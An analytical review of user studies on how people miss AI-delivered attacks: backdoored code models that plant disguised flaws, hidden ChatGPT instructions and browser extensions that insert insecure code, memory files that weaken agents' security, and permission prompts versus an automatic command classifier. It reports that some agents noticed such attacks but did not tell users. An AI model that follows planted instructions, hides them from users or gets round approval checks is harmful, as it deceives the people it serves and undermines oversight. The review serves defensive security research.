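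The comparison also doesn't measure how carefully anyone read the code. A programmer who pastes without looking will accept clean and poisoned code alike, and so will one who studies every line but has never heard of cross-site scripting. They need different kinds of help, since more time to review would do little for the second. Yan and colleagues, who watched the sessions and held the interviews, say that the nine participants copied and pasted the code without reviewing it thoroughly. They may well be right, but the acceptance counts can't confirm it. The paper reports neither how long people spent reading nor how many noticed a payload.

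Whether people notice a payload also matters for repairing a poisoned model. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) present a system that traces a malicious suggestion back to the training examples responsible, and test it on attacks including the one by Yan and colleagues. The system starts from a user's report of a bad suggestion, which a programmer who doesn't notice the payload won't send.

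### Security experience

Yan and colleagues expected the six participants with security experience to accept less poisoned code than the other four. Five of the six left at least one payload suggestion unchanged, as did all four of the others. The difference was not significant (χ² = 0.74).

P10 accounts for the whole difference, and P10's edits had nothing to do with security. If experience were irrelevant and exactly one of the ten programmers edited both suggestions, there would still be a 60% chance that this person was in the group of six.

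The experiment had little chance of detecting a benefit from security experience. At least five of the six participants with that experience would have had to resist for an exact test to reach the 5% threshold, even if all four of the others accepted. Even if security experience cut acceptance from 100% to 50%, an experiment of this size would detect the effect only about 11% of the time.

All six participants with security experience kept both payloads. The exact 95% confidence interval for that proportion starts at 54%, so it is unlikely that most people with a similar background would have removed at least one of these flaws under the same conditions. Security experience could still have a smaller benefit, or a larger one for people who know these two weaknesses well, since a doctorate in security doesn't necessarily involve writing web templates. The group without security experience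 had also taken cybersecurity courses, so the study compared people with more and less security training and included nobody without any.

### Whether the disguise mattered

To measure the effect of disguise, researchers would have to compare the miss rates of two similar groups, one given the rewritten payload and the other given the same flaw in its plain form, with everything else identical. Yan and colleagues compared disguised flaws only with clean code for another task, so they did not measure how often programmers miss the plain version.

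The ten users in Oh and colleagues' study, whose generation tool offered plainly visible flaws, are not a reliable comparison group for this experiment. Seven of them accepted every payload, compared with all ten programmers here, but the flaws, tasks and participants differed, and each developer in the earlier study did three poisoned tasks instead of one. Even if those differences had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 21% of the time.

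The earlier result shows that any such test is difficult, because if people already accept 80% or 90% of plain payloads, a disguise can't raise acceptance much. It can only fool someone who reads the code and would have recognised the flaw in its plain form. If Yan and colleagues had added a group of ten who were shown the plain payload, at least five of them would have had to remove it for the difference to be statistically significant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 80% to 95%, a study would need about 75 people per group.

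None of the ten participants was led by strange-looking code to remove a payload. The study therefore rules out, with some confidence, the possibility that rewriting code to hide a flaw backfires by making it look suspicious.

Other experiments vary how easy a problem is to see, though none fills the gap exactly. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people to review a change to a Java program that contained one of two flaws, assigned at random. An SQL injection with the familiar pattern in full view was found by 52 of 80 reviewers (65%), but only 14 of 66 (21%) found a missing check that let users enter a negative number to their own advantage. Because detection was well above zero, a disguise could have reduced it more here than in the programming tasks. But the two flaws also differ in familiarity. Reviewers who caught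 the SQL injection often explained that it was common and easy to notice, so it may have stood out because they had seen it before.

Rewriting can also make code harder to understand. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, asked 50 computer science undergraduates to predict the output of short functions. They were right 40% of the time with the original code and 31% with the most heavily altered versions, and altered code took them about a minute longer on average. The pattern was less consistent in Python, where some versions with renamed variables were no harder than the original. The students weren't looking for flaws, though, and a reviewer who struggles to understand code might become suspicious of it instead of approving it.

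The closest match in design is in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023), where three software engineers who knew about poisoning searched training data for planted cues, in sets of 375 code examples. They found every cue of the plainest kind and about 4% of the disguised ones. The disguised set took them 126 minutes on average, compared with 44 for the plain set, and nearly everything they flagged in it was harmless. The plain cue was identical each time, so once an engineer had noticed the repetition, a text search could find the rest. A programmer who receives a single poisoned suggestion has no repeated pattern to find and has to recognise the flaw itself.

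## Hidden instructions and a tampered browser, tested on 21 ChatGPT users

The user study in *Beware EviLLM*, which ran from November 2024 to May 2025, tested two attacks on 21 ChatGPT users. Neither attack changed the model, whereas Yan and colleagues used a backdoored model trained to write flawed code. Eight participants used an account with hidden custom instructions for ChatGPT to write insecure code. For the other thirteen, a browser extension replaced the code they copied from ChatGPT with an insecure version before they pasted it. Seventeen of the 21 submitted code with both planted flaws, and the researchers recorded nobody who recognised either attack.

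### Volunteers, tasks and surveys

The participants were unpaid volunteers interested in the research. Fourteen were master's or doctoral students and seven were at bachelor's level. The researchers describe them as mostly graduate students with formal security training. Eight rated their programming as advanced, twelve as intermediate and one as beginner. Sixteen said they always or often used ChatGPT for programming.

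Participants had to use ChatGPT to write two Python programs: a website back end that saves visitors' comments in a database and retrieves the latest five, and a system that encrypts and decrypts text. The browser attack was meant to introduce an SQL injection vulnerability into the first and weak cryptography into the second. Participants entered their finished code in text boxes on a web page, so they may have had less reason to run or reread it than they would in a real project.

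The paper doesn't report what the researchers told participants about the study's purpose, or whether they debriefed them. Some volunteers may have known the project was about security, which would probably have made them more alert than usual.

There was no time limit, and most people spent about half an hour on the tasks. Several developers in the study by Oh and colleagues blamed a lack of time for their insecure code, but that explanation is harder to apply here. The researchers in the ChatGPT study still suggest that "task pressure" turned moderate trust in ChatGPT into over-reliance. This is speculation, because they did not vary the pressure or measure how trust changed during the tasks.

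Before the tasks, participants answered a survey about their background and their use of ChatGPT. Afterwards, they answered another about how confident they were about the task, how accurate and helpful they had found ChatGPT, and whether they had considered that its code might contain errors or something malicious. It included an open question about whether they had noticed anything unusual.

### Seventeen people with both flaws, and four with neither

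The researchers used static analysis and manual review to find that 7 of 8 people with hidden instructions and 10 of 13 with the tampered browser submitted code with both flaws. The exact 95% intervals are 47% to nearly 100% for the hidden instructions and 46% to 95% for the browser. The paper's headline result is that these people did not notice the flaws, but the researchers did not measure noticing directly.

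The table includes 22 people who tried an earlier version of the browser extension. The researchers treated them as a pilot and left them out of the main results, along with five people who did not finish.

| Group | People | Level of study | Both flaws | One flaw | Neither flaw | Noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | 8 | 8 master's | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tampered browser | 13 | 7 bachelor's, 2 master's, 4 doctoral | 10 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
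| Tampered browser, pilot | 22 | 14 master's, 8 doctoral | 2 | 3 | 17 | 4 |

The researchers attribute the eighth person's clean code to a shortcoming in the study's design, although "7 of 8 did not notice" suggests that this person noticed. They give the same explanation for a participant labeled A12, one of three people in the browser group who submitted neither flaw. The other two were A15, who had never used ChatGPT for programming and typed every line instead of copying it, so the extension had nothing to replace, and A16, who mistook the unexpected paste for something left over from a previous participant. None of the 21 participants identified the problem, with an exact confidence interval of 0 to 16%.

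The evidence for even this count is weak, especially for the hidden instructions. All eight people in that group left the open question blank. The researchers interpret the blanks as passive acceptance, but someone could have seen the weak encryption, decided it was good enough for an exercise and not bothered to mention it. Showing participants their own code and asking whether it was secure would have given a clearer answer. The browser group's replies are more informative. Eight wrote that they had noticed nothing, and A17 thought ChatGPT had perhaps been slower than usual.

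Each of the 21 participants submitted either both flaws or neither. If people had avoided the flaws by recognizing them, we would expect some to catch the SQL injection and miss the weak encryption, or the reverse. The pattern fits better with people pasting whatever they received, in which case their code had the flaws only if the attack reached them.

### Four people who caught the tampered browser

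Four participants in the pilot noticed that something was wrong, and none of them submitted either flaw. C14 saw that the browser marked ChatGPT's page as not secure even though its certificate was valid. C14 then copied the code both with ChatGPT's copy button and by hand, compared the two versions on a comparison website, and found that they differed for the comments task. D4 also found that the button produced different, insecure code, and retrieved the original by opening ChatGPT's reply for editing. C4 noticed an SQL injection and asked ChatGPT to avoid it. The fourth, C9, left no comment.

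Of these, only C4 clearly reacted to a weakness in the code itself. C14's first clue was the browser's warning, which C14 then investigated. C18 also saw the warning, in the main study, but didn't investigate it and submitted code with both flaws.

The researchers had good reason to exclude the pilot, since they changed the extension afterwards, but this removed all four participants who had caught the attack. It is unclear whether the new version was harder to notice. If the change had no effect, all four would still have been among the 22 pilot participants, rather than the later 13, about 14% of the time.

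All four were doctoral students, but this doesn't show that expertise helps. The two people in the pilot who submitted both flaws were also doctoral students, as were three of the ten who did so in the main study. The early extension often failed, and it may have worked more often for the doctoral students, giving them more chances both to catch the attack and to miss it.

The study had no control group, but because of those failures, many pilot participants in effect did the same tasks with an ordinary version of ChatGPT. Of the 22 people in the pilot, 17 submitted neither flaw. ChatGPT users therefore probably did not often introduce these flaws on their own, and most of the insecure code in the main study probably came from the attack. This is only a rough comparison, because the researchers did not plan it and some of the 17 had received insecure code and rejected it.

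Someone with a tampered browser can review ChatGPT's answer line by line and still submit a flaw, because the code on the screen is clean, so the code has to be reviewed after pasting. But the user can also compare the pasted code with the code on the screen, and even someone who knows nothing about SQL injection can see a difference between the two.

People may find it hard to tell that a browser has altered a page when they have no original to compare it with. In *Outer Limits* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 219 people looked at two Reddit posts. For some of them, a browser extension had replaced the posts and comments with others from the same forum. People who saw the altered pages and people who saw the real ones gave similar ratings when judging whether the content had been altered, and a warning that the posts might have been changed made no significant difference. The data rule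 out a difference of half a standard deviation or more, but the researchers chose that limit after collecting the data. The owner of one of the two real posts had also deleted it, so the real page may have looked odd and made the altered pages seem more normal by comparison.

### Why the two attacks cannot be ranked

Hidden instructions fooled 7 of 8 participants (88%) and a tampered browser fooled 10 of 13 (77%), but this is weak evidence that hidden instructions fool more people. If the 21 participants were split at random into groups of eight and thirteen, a gap at least this large would appear about 64% of the time.

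The paper doesn't describe random assignment, and the groups differed. Everyone in the hidden-instructions group was a master's student from the first phase of the study. The browser group came from a later phase, and more than half of its members were at bachelor's level.

The researchers kept participants from the hidden-instructions pilot because that attack had worked consistently, but dropped those who had used the early browser extension. If they had kept everyone, 12 of 35 people in the browser condition (34%) would have submitted both flaws. That figure would be a poor measure of vigilance because it mostly reflects a faulty extension. The main results have the same problem to a lesser degree, since each percentage depends on both how reliably the attack delivered its payload and how well people resisted it.

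Participants with hidden instructions could also see the insecure code, and whatever ChatGPT wrote about it, before they copied anything, while those with the tampered browser could see the flaw only after pasting. GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship at the time, generated the insecure code for the hidden instructions, and a much smaller Llama model generated it for the browser attack. Ranking the two attacks fairly would require random assignment, comparable flaws and a record of which payloads reached each person.

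### Expecting errors but not sabotage

The paper doesn't break down the confidence ratings, but it reports that more confident participants submitted slightly more flaws (r = 0.19, p = 0.42). With only 21 participants, an approximate 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.26 to 0.57, so greater confidence could have gone with somewhat fewer flaws or considerably more. The correlation also can't show whether confident people check less carefully, because it compares 17 people who submitted flaws with four who avoided them for reasons other than spotting them.

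Only one correlation was statistically significant. People who had more often considered that ChatGPT's output might be malicious submitted fewer flaws (r = −0.44, p = 0.04). The researchers conclude cautiously that such awareness was associated with fewer missed vulnerabilities. The same objection applies here, because the survey came after the tasks and an odd experience during the session could have influenced the answers. The researchers also compared nine factors, including this one, with the number of flaws. If none of the nine mattered and they were independent, there would still be a 37% chance of at least one significant result.

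Many participants evidently expected ChatGPT to make mistakes but did not expect sabotage. Seventeen of the 21 said they had definitely or probably considered that it could make errors, though at least 13 of those 17 still submitted both flaws. Nine participants said they had rarely considered that the output might be malicious or harmful, and four said never, which together is 62% of the sample (exact interval 38% to 82%).

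People who rarely think about an attack may still believe it is possible, and giving little thought to a threat that seldom occurs may be sensible. The question was also about ChatGPT's output, while the attacks went through the user's account and browser. Someone could be quite sceptical of ChatGPT and never wonder whether a browser extension had changed the code it wrote.

The researchers stress that participants gave these answers "even after witnessing such an attack", but those who hadn't recognised the attack had no reason to think they had witnessed one. General awareness of the risk didn't reliably protect people either. Of the eight who had considered malicious output more often than rarely, at least four submitted both flaws.

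### What is left to inspect when the model is honest

Custom instructions are text that users save in ChatGPT's settings, for example to say which programming language they prefer. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, they apply immediately to all chats. If an intruder writes them, the programmer's own request still looks normal, and the model follows the instructions as if they came from the account holder. Testing the same model from another account would not reveal the problem. The programmer could find the instructions in the settings, but in June 2025 the researchers found that ChatGPT did not display them during a normal chat. In everyday use, the programmer therefore has mainly the finished code to inspect.

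ChatGPT's explanation of the code could also reveal the hidden instructions, but evidence from a related feature suggests that this would be unusual. In *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) saved insecure preferences in the memory that chatbots keep between conversations. In their scenario, the preferences came from a developer who had asked for a shortcut while debugging, not from an attacker. They then requested code in new chats, collecting 300 replies from each chatbot, and repeated the test with the preference typed into the request.

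| | ChatGPT, saved | ChatGPT, typed | Gemini, saved | Gemini, typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that mentioned the preference | 2.3% | 56.3% | 10.3% | 57.3% |
| Vulnerable replies with a security warning | 27.6% | 67.4% | 15.2% | 57.5% |

The chatbots thus disclosed a preference least often when the user was most likely to have forgotten it. A person whose account had been tampered with would never have known about the preference. These tests date from July and August 2025. Newer models may behave differently, and so may custom instructions. When Chen and colleagues supplied the same text as a system prompt (a developer's background instructions to a model), ChatGPT mentioned it in 15% of its replies and Gemini in 29%.

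Coding agents face a similar problem because they load a file of standing instructions from the project at the start of each session. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) gave agents files that discouraged defensive checks. The files had only a small and inconsistent effect on the security of the code, but the agents differed greatly in what they told the user. Claude Code mentioned the file in about two thirds of its final messages. In one, it said it had left out extra checks because of the file's instructions and warned that malformed input could still cause a fault.

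The other agent, OpenCode, ran on two models and mentioned the file almost only in its reasoning, the working notes a model produces before it answers. In 18 sessions these notes described the file as an attack, but only four of the final messages mentioned the file at all. Recognising the attack also did not reliably lead to secure code. In one session the model decided to disregard the file but still wrote an insecure solution to a task it had solved securely without the file.

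## One dangerous command among routine ones, tested on 1,053 people

A harmful command from a coding agent can do damage before anyone reviews the result, so the permission prompt may be the user's only chance to stop it. In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command in place of a routine one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. An automatic classifier, a second model that reviews commands before they run, blocked it in 937 cases (89%). Anthropic published few details, and approval fatigue is only one possible reason so few testers blocked the command.

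### What the testers saw

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study. It calls them "paid professional testers" in its post and "paid developers" in its chart of the results. It doesn't report their experience, pay or whether they had used a coding agent before. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not in their own projects, and knew that they were being evaluated but not on what.

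Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, has a manual mode in which it asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to the company's *Choose a permission mode*. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one such prompt to show a dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. It gives no example of a command and doesn't say whether every tester saw the same one.

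The experiment therefore measured whether testers approved the command, not whether they noticed the danger. A tester who recognised the danger but approved the command because it was only a test counts as a miss, and one who refused because the command seemed irrelevant counts as a catch. Anthropic reports no interviews that would identify such cases.

### Human and automatic approval of the same commands

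With this many people, chance has little influence on the overall rate, and the exact 95% interval runs from about 12% to 16%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The other two numbers in this table follow from the totals:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
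| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers rarely caught the commands that the classifier missed. They blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that it allowed (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (15%). Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), six more than the classifier alone.

People might do better if software handled the routine prompts and they saw only the doubtful ones. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Ting Yan, 2026) tested a version of this with people from outside the software industry. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond its instructions, such as buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who were asked about every action blocked 59.6% of the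 seven. In another group, a model allowed eight harmless actions without asking and sent the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones, to the participant. This group blocked 53.9%. Seeing fewer prompts did not visibly improve people's decisions, although 18 prompts may be too few to tire people.

### Fatigue, or who reaches fifty prompts

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time. Those who saw it after 50 or more prompts blocked it about 5% of the time, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat. Anthropic concludes that people did worse as sessions got longer, which is a pattern approval fatigue would produce.

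But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, not the same people before and after they got tired. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised the command's position. If the vendor inserted it after a fixed time, for example, the testers who had answered fifty prompts by then would mostly be those who approved quickly.

Suppose careful testers block 25% of dangerous commands, hasty ones block 5%, and neither rate changes during the session. If 60% of those who see the command early are careful, their rate is 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 5% = 17%. If only hasty testers reach fifty prompts, the late rate is 5%. These rates match the published decline, though no one in the example tires. Dropout could also make the effect of fatigue look smaller than it is, if the testers who tired most quit before their fiftieth prompt.

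Choosing the position at random in advance would solve only part of the problem, because a tester assigned a dangerous command at prompt 60 might finish the task at prompt 45 and never see it. Researchers could make the task long enough for everyone to reach prompt 60. They could also randomly place the command at prompt 10 or 60 and compare only testers who completed at least 60 prompts.

Anthropic gives no group sizes for the decline either. If the blocking rate stayed between 5% and 17% throughout, at most about 300 testers could have seen the command after fifty prompts, given the overall rate of 13.6%. If there were 300, about 15 blocked it, and the 95% interval is 3% to 8%. If there were only 40, two blocked it, and the interval is 0.6% to 17%, which would leave the decline itself in doubt.

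Fatigue would explain few of the misses even if it caused the whole decline. About 83% of testers approved the command when it appeared early in the session. If that rate had held throughout, about 179 testers would have blocked the command instead of 143, so the decline accounts for roughly 36 of the 910 misses. However, testers could already have formed a habit of approving prompts in earlier work.

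Other evidence suggests that such habits develop over months. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners who use AI agents. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, about a third said they had become less careful with requests over time, and a fifth said they approved them by default. These are self-reports, and people may be reluctant to admit carelessness.

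Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second, and they wrote fewer comments on the code. Over the same months, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient. Because the study compares each reviewer with themselves, a change in who was reviewing can't easily explain the rise. But the study didn't measure code quality, and if the agents improved, reviewers may have been right to trust them more. The shift was modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a later analysis of the same data, found no matching population-level change in the wording of reviewers' comments.

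### Testers with no project to protect

The miss rate of 86% could overstate how often developers approve dangerous commands in their own work. The testers had little to lose, and someone who lets an agent delete files in a disposable environment may have judged the stakes correctly. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. People also know which of their own files matter, while the testers were in unfamiliar surroundings.

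On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session involved and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier.

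This comparison involves real projects but has its own weaknesses. Users had chosen how to approve commands, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and all of them had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. The figures are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. They give some support to the claim that the classifier is safer than typical manual approval, but they can't show whether developers would miss 86% of dangerous commands in their own projects.

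Researchers could test that directly by changing the text of a prompt in people's own projects, without running anything harmful.

### An obvious command, if you can read it

Anthropic describes the commands as clearly dangerous, which should have made them easier to catch. People who read the prompts may miss subtle commands more often. But people who approve without reading are equally likely to miss both kinds, so the overall miss rate for subtle commands might be only slightly higher.

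The person answering a prompt may also not understand a command whose danger is obvious to the person who designed the test. Most approval prompts in existing products show a raw command on a single line, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) says gives users the least information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. Rest would not help a tester who read the dangerous command without understanding it, but a plain description of what the command would do might help.

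The prompts in Ting Yan's experiment described each action in plain language, and people blocked far more of the unwanted actions than Anthropic's testers did. The difference can't be attributed to the wording alone, because Yan's experiment also used familiar actions, such as spending money and reading private messages, and seven of the 18 were unwanted. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command per session, and miss rates may differ when threats are frequent, as they are in the approval game in the next section.

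Obvious commands are probably easier for the classifier too. In March 2026 Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what the user had authorised. It missed 17% of them, compared with 11% in the August experiment. The company may have improved the classifier in between, and 52 cases are too few for a close comparison, since the 95% interval around 17% runs from about 8% to 30%.

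### Catch rates without false alarms

A tester who rejected every seventh prompt without reading any would block about 14% of dangerous commands, roughly the same share as the real testers blocked. The catch rate is therefore hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, which Anthropic does not report for either the testers or the classifier in the August experiment.

Its usage data give a rough estimate of how often the testers rejected routine commands. Claude Code users reject about 3% of permission prompts. If the testers rejected routine commands at the same rate, they were four or five times as likely to reject the dangerous one, so they had some ability to distinguish it from the others. But the 3% comes from different people doing different work, and some of their rejections were presumably justified.

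In Anthropic's March tests on 10,000 real actions from its own staff's sessions, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The classifier works in two stages, a quick filter and then a slower check of whatever the filter flags. The filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. In a separate test with 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, however, adding the slower check raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 5.7%. Comparing only catch rates would therefore be misleading, because it would favor the filter alone, which wrongly blocks harmless actions about twenty times as often.

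If the false-alarm rate was still near 0.4% in August, the classifier didn't reach 89% by blocking indiscriminately. But the rate may have differed by then, because Anthropic had changed the classifier since March and a company's staff may use an agent differently from its customers.

Ting Yan reported that participants who had to decide on each action rejected about 60% of the actions they should have blocked and 5.9% of the necessary ones, so they were clearly distinguishing between the two.

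### The company's interest in the result

Anthropic published the experiment in the post announcing that the classifier would become the default, and a result in favour of manual approval would have conflicted with that decision. The change also has commercial benefits. The company says business customers who use the classifier complete about 25% more code submissions, and on the same day it published Vorwerck (2026), *Running auto mode in production*, which uses customers' experiences to promote the feature.

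Anthropic's motive to find this result doesn't make it wrong, and the difference between 143 and 937 is too large for small analysis choices to explain. An outside vendor recorded the approvals, and Anthropic discloses that the classifier missed 11% of the commands. The company had acknowledged in March that the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

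The choice of test commands could matter more. The classifier works from more than twenty rules about what to block. If Anthropic picked commands that closely matched those rules, the classifier had an advantage it might not have with other dangerous commands. The post doesn't explain who picked the commands or how. Outsiders could check this if Anthropic published the commands, the instructions to testers and the position of each dangerous prompt. Anthropic has been more open with other research. It released a full paper with *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts chose their AI agent's favoured option 86% of the time.

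### What a 97% approval rate can tell us

Anthropic interprets the 97% approval rate among real users as a sign that many approve by reflex. The experiment makes that more plausible, but the rate is weak evidence for it when dangerous commands are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, users who caught every dangerous command would have an approval rate less than a tenth of a percentage point lower than users who caught 13.6% of them.

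The 39% rejection rate for plans shows that users are willing to disagree with the agent, but they have many more reasons to reject a plan than a routine command that carries out a plan they have already approved. They may reject a plan because they prefer another design or realise that they explained the task badly.

Changes in the rate are also hard to interpret. In March Anthropic put it at 93%. The rise to 97% could mean that users had become more careless or that agents were proposing fewer unsuitable commands. The mix of prompts could also have changed, because users can set rules that approve some commands automatically. By June 2026, about half of the users active in the terminal version had written at least one such rule for shell commands.

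Approval rates don't capture supervision by users who watch the agent and step in. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary. Digital Watch reports a similar pattern in Anthropic's earlier usage data in *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted more often. The Decoder is more sceptical of the same data in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, stressing that the increase in interruptions was small. Interrupting can keep a long task on course, but it comes too late to stop a command that deletes files within a second of approval.

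## A one-minute approval game with 409,000 decisions

Unlike Anthropic's testers, who each met one dangerous command without warning, players of a public browser game from the same year knew that some commands were dangerous. They had sixty seconds to approve or deny commands from an imaginary coding agent. The game's author analysed 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 runs in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (scalex.dev, August 2026). Players missed about a third of the threats on average. They caught most commands that would obviously destroy files, but missed about half of those that hid a harmful action behind a familiar name.

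### Runs, not people

The game is an engineer's project with self-selected players, and its author says it is not an academic study. Many players came from the programmers' forum Hacker News, where the author, posting as Wirbelwind, announced the game in a May 2026 thread, *Continue?*. One commenter had never used a coding agent on their own computer, another couldn't really play because they didn't know JavaScript tools, and a third approved everything on purpose.

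The figures count runs, and the number of people who played is unknown. Some people played more than once, and the game tells players which answers were wrong, so they could do better the next time. A few players sent made-up scores straight to the game's server, according to scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, including one who claimed to have reviewed 465 commands in a minute. The author doesn't say whether the published figures include such scores.

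Two groups of runs affect the average miss rate of 33.7% in opposite directions. In 7% of runs, the player approved every command. In another 14.4%, the player caught every threat but blocked more than a fifth of the harmless commands. If the average gives each run equal weight, leaving out the first group would lower it to about 29%, and leaving out only the second would raise it to about 39%. Leaving out both would give 34%, so together they have little effect on the headline figure of one in three.

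### Harm in plain sight and harm behind a familiar name

The miss rate varied widely by type of threat:

| Type of threat | Example | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | Deleting every file on the computer | 11.7% |
| Lasting system changes | Adding a task that the computer will run on a schedule | 23.8% |
| Data theft or code execution | Installing a package whose name imitates a well-known one | 33.4% |
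| Reading credentials or other private files | Displaying the file that holds the user's Amazon cloud keys | 35.0% |

Besides visibility, these types differ in how directly they cause harm. A command that deletes everything is plainly harmful, while one that displays a key does damage only if the agent or someone else then misuses the key. Players also disputed some of the game's threat labels. One disputed command, `cat ~/.zshrc`, displays a settings file for the terminal, and players approved it 45.9% of the time. Several commenters said they keep no secrets in that file, and one publishes it. Someone who approves the command for that reason hasn't overlooked anything, so the 35.0% includes some deliberate decisions.

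Three commands give better evidence about visibility. Programmers type `npm run` and a name to start a script saved in a JavaScript project's settings, but the name doesn't determine what the script does. In the game, `npm run analyze` appeared to measure the size of a program but also sent data to an outside server. Players approved it 64.7% of the time, the highest rate among the game's 37 threats. They also approved harmful scripts called `setup` (48.0%) and `deploy` (44.9%).

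Players missed these three commands in 52.5% of 9,482 decisions, compared with 28.4% for other threats of the same general kind. Without those three commands, data theft and code execution would have been only slightly harder to catch than lasting system changes.

The contents of the `analyze` script were on screen, in a log of the agent's work just above the prompt. According to scalex.dev, players may not have read the log closely. They may also have read it without working out in a few seconds what a dense line of code would do. The game gave them some reason to trust the script's name, because it counted the similar command `npm run build` as harmless and marked one commenter's decision to block it as a mistake.

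Chance can't explain a gap this large over so many decisions, but the comparison rests on only three hidden scripts. Players missed five other threats, including the disputed settings file, more often than they missed `npm run deploy`. To isolate the effect of visibility, the author could randomly assign half the players to see a harmful action in the prompt itself and the other half to see the same action hidden behind a script name.

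In a real project, the approval request may contain nothing suspicious. A commenter in Wirbelwind's thread pointed out that an agent may not need approval to edit the files a script uses, and may then request it only for the familiar command that runs the script. The user would have to inspect the earlier edits to find the danger.

### Catching everything by blocking everything

In 35.2% of runs the player caught every threat. That is a modest result, because an average run had only three or four threats among about ten commands. If every player had a two-in-three chance of catching each threat, between 20% and 30% of runs would be perfect by luck.

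Players caught every threat while blocking at most a fifth of the harmless commands in only 20.8% of all runs. In the rest of the perfect runs, about four in ten, they blocked more, and some players blocked everything. Blocking everything scored well early on. One commenter reported getting 6,711 points this way, although 2,800 was later enough for the top 5%. Wirbelwind then made the strategy less rewarding and gave it its own title, "Human Bottleneck".

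Some harmless commands looked more dangerous to players than real threats did:

| Command | How the game counted it | Share of players who blocked it |
|---|---|---|
| `npm config set registry https://npm.internal` (download packages from a company server) | Harmless | 59% |
| `npm run deploy` | Harmful | 55% |
| `npm run setup` | Harmful | 52% |
| `rm -rf dist/` (delete the output of an earlier build) | Harmless | 45% |
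| `kill $(lsof -t -i:3000)` (stop whatever is using a network port) | Harmless | 43% |
| `npm run analyze` | Harmful | 35% |

The author chose these harmless commands because players often blocked them, so they don't show the game's overall false-alarm rate, which scalex.dev doesn't report. Some of the blocks were also defensible. A commenter argued that changing where a project gets its packages is a warning sign, and Wirbelwind agreed to reclassify that command as a threat, but the August analysis lists it as harmless.

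Players blocked 88% of obviously destructive commands. Many of these start with `rm -rf`, which deletes files without asking for confirmation. A harmless command that starts the same way was blocked by 45% of players, so the high catch rate may come partly from players who refuse anything that starts with `rm -rf`. But players weren't judging by that alone, or they would have blocked the harmless command about as often as the destructive ones.

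Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell threats from harmless items from the readiness to call something a threat. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, call the first sensitivity, written *d′*, and the second the criterion. The usual formula is

*d′* = *z*(share of threats blocked) − *z*(share of harmless items blocked)

where *z* converts a share into standard deviations above or below the middle of a normal curve. Take two players who each block 67% of threats. One also blocks 10% of harmless commands, which gives a *d′* of about 1.7. The other blocks 67% of those too, so their *d′* is zero and they could have decided by rolling a die. Their miss rates are identical.

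### What the clock can and cannot explain

The game can't measure the effect of time pressure because every player had the same sixty seconds. Comparing fast and slow players wouldn't measure it either. A player may get through few commands because they read carefully, or because they make mistakes, each of which freezes the game for a couple of seconds.

*Email fraud* (Jones, Towse and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect of time pressure by assigning it at random. In the study, 224 university students and staff judged 36 emails, half of which were phishing (fraudulent messages that try to obtain personal details or money). Some participants had five minutes for the whole task. The others worked at their own pace, and most took ten to fifteen minutes. Average *d′* was 1.00 with the limit and 1.19 without it. For someone with no bias towards either answer, those scores mean catching about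 69% and 72% of the phishing emails. The effect was statistically significant but small, and a deadline may affect people differently when they read emails than when they read commands.

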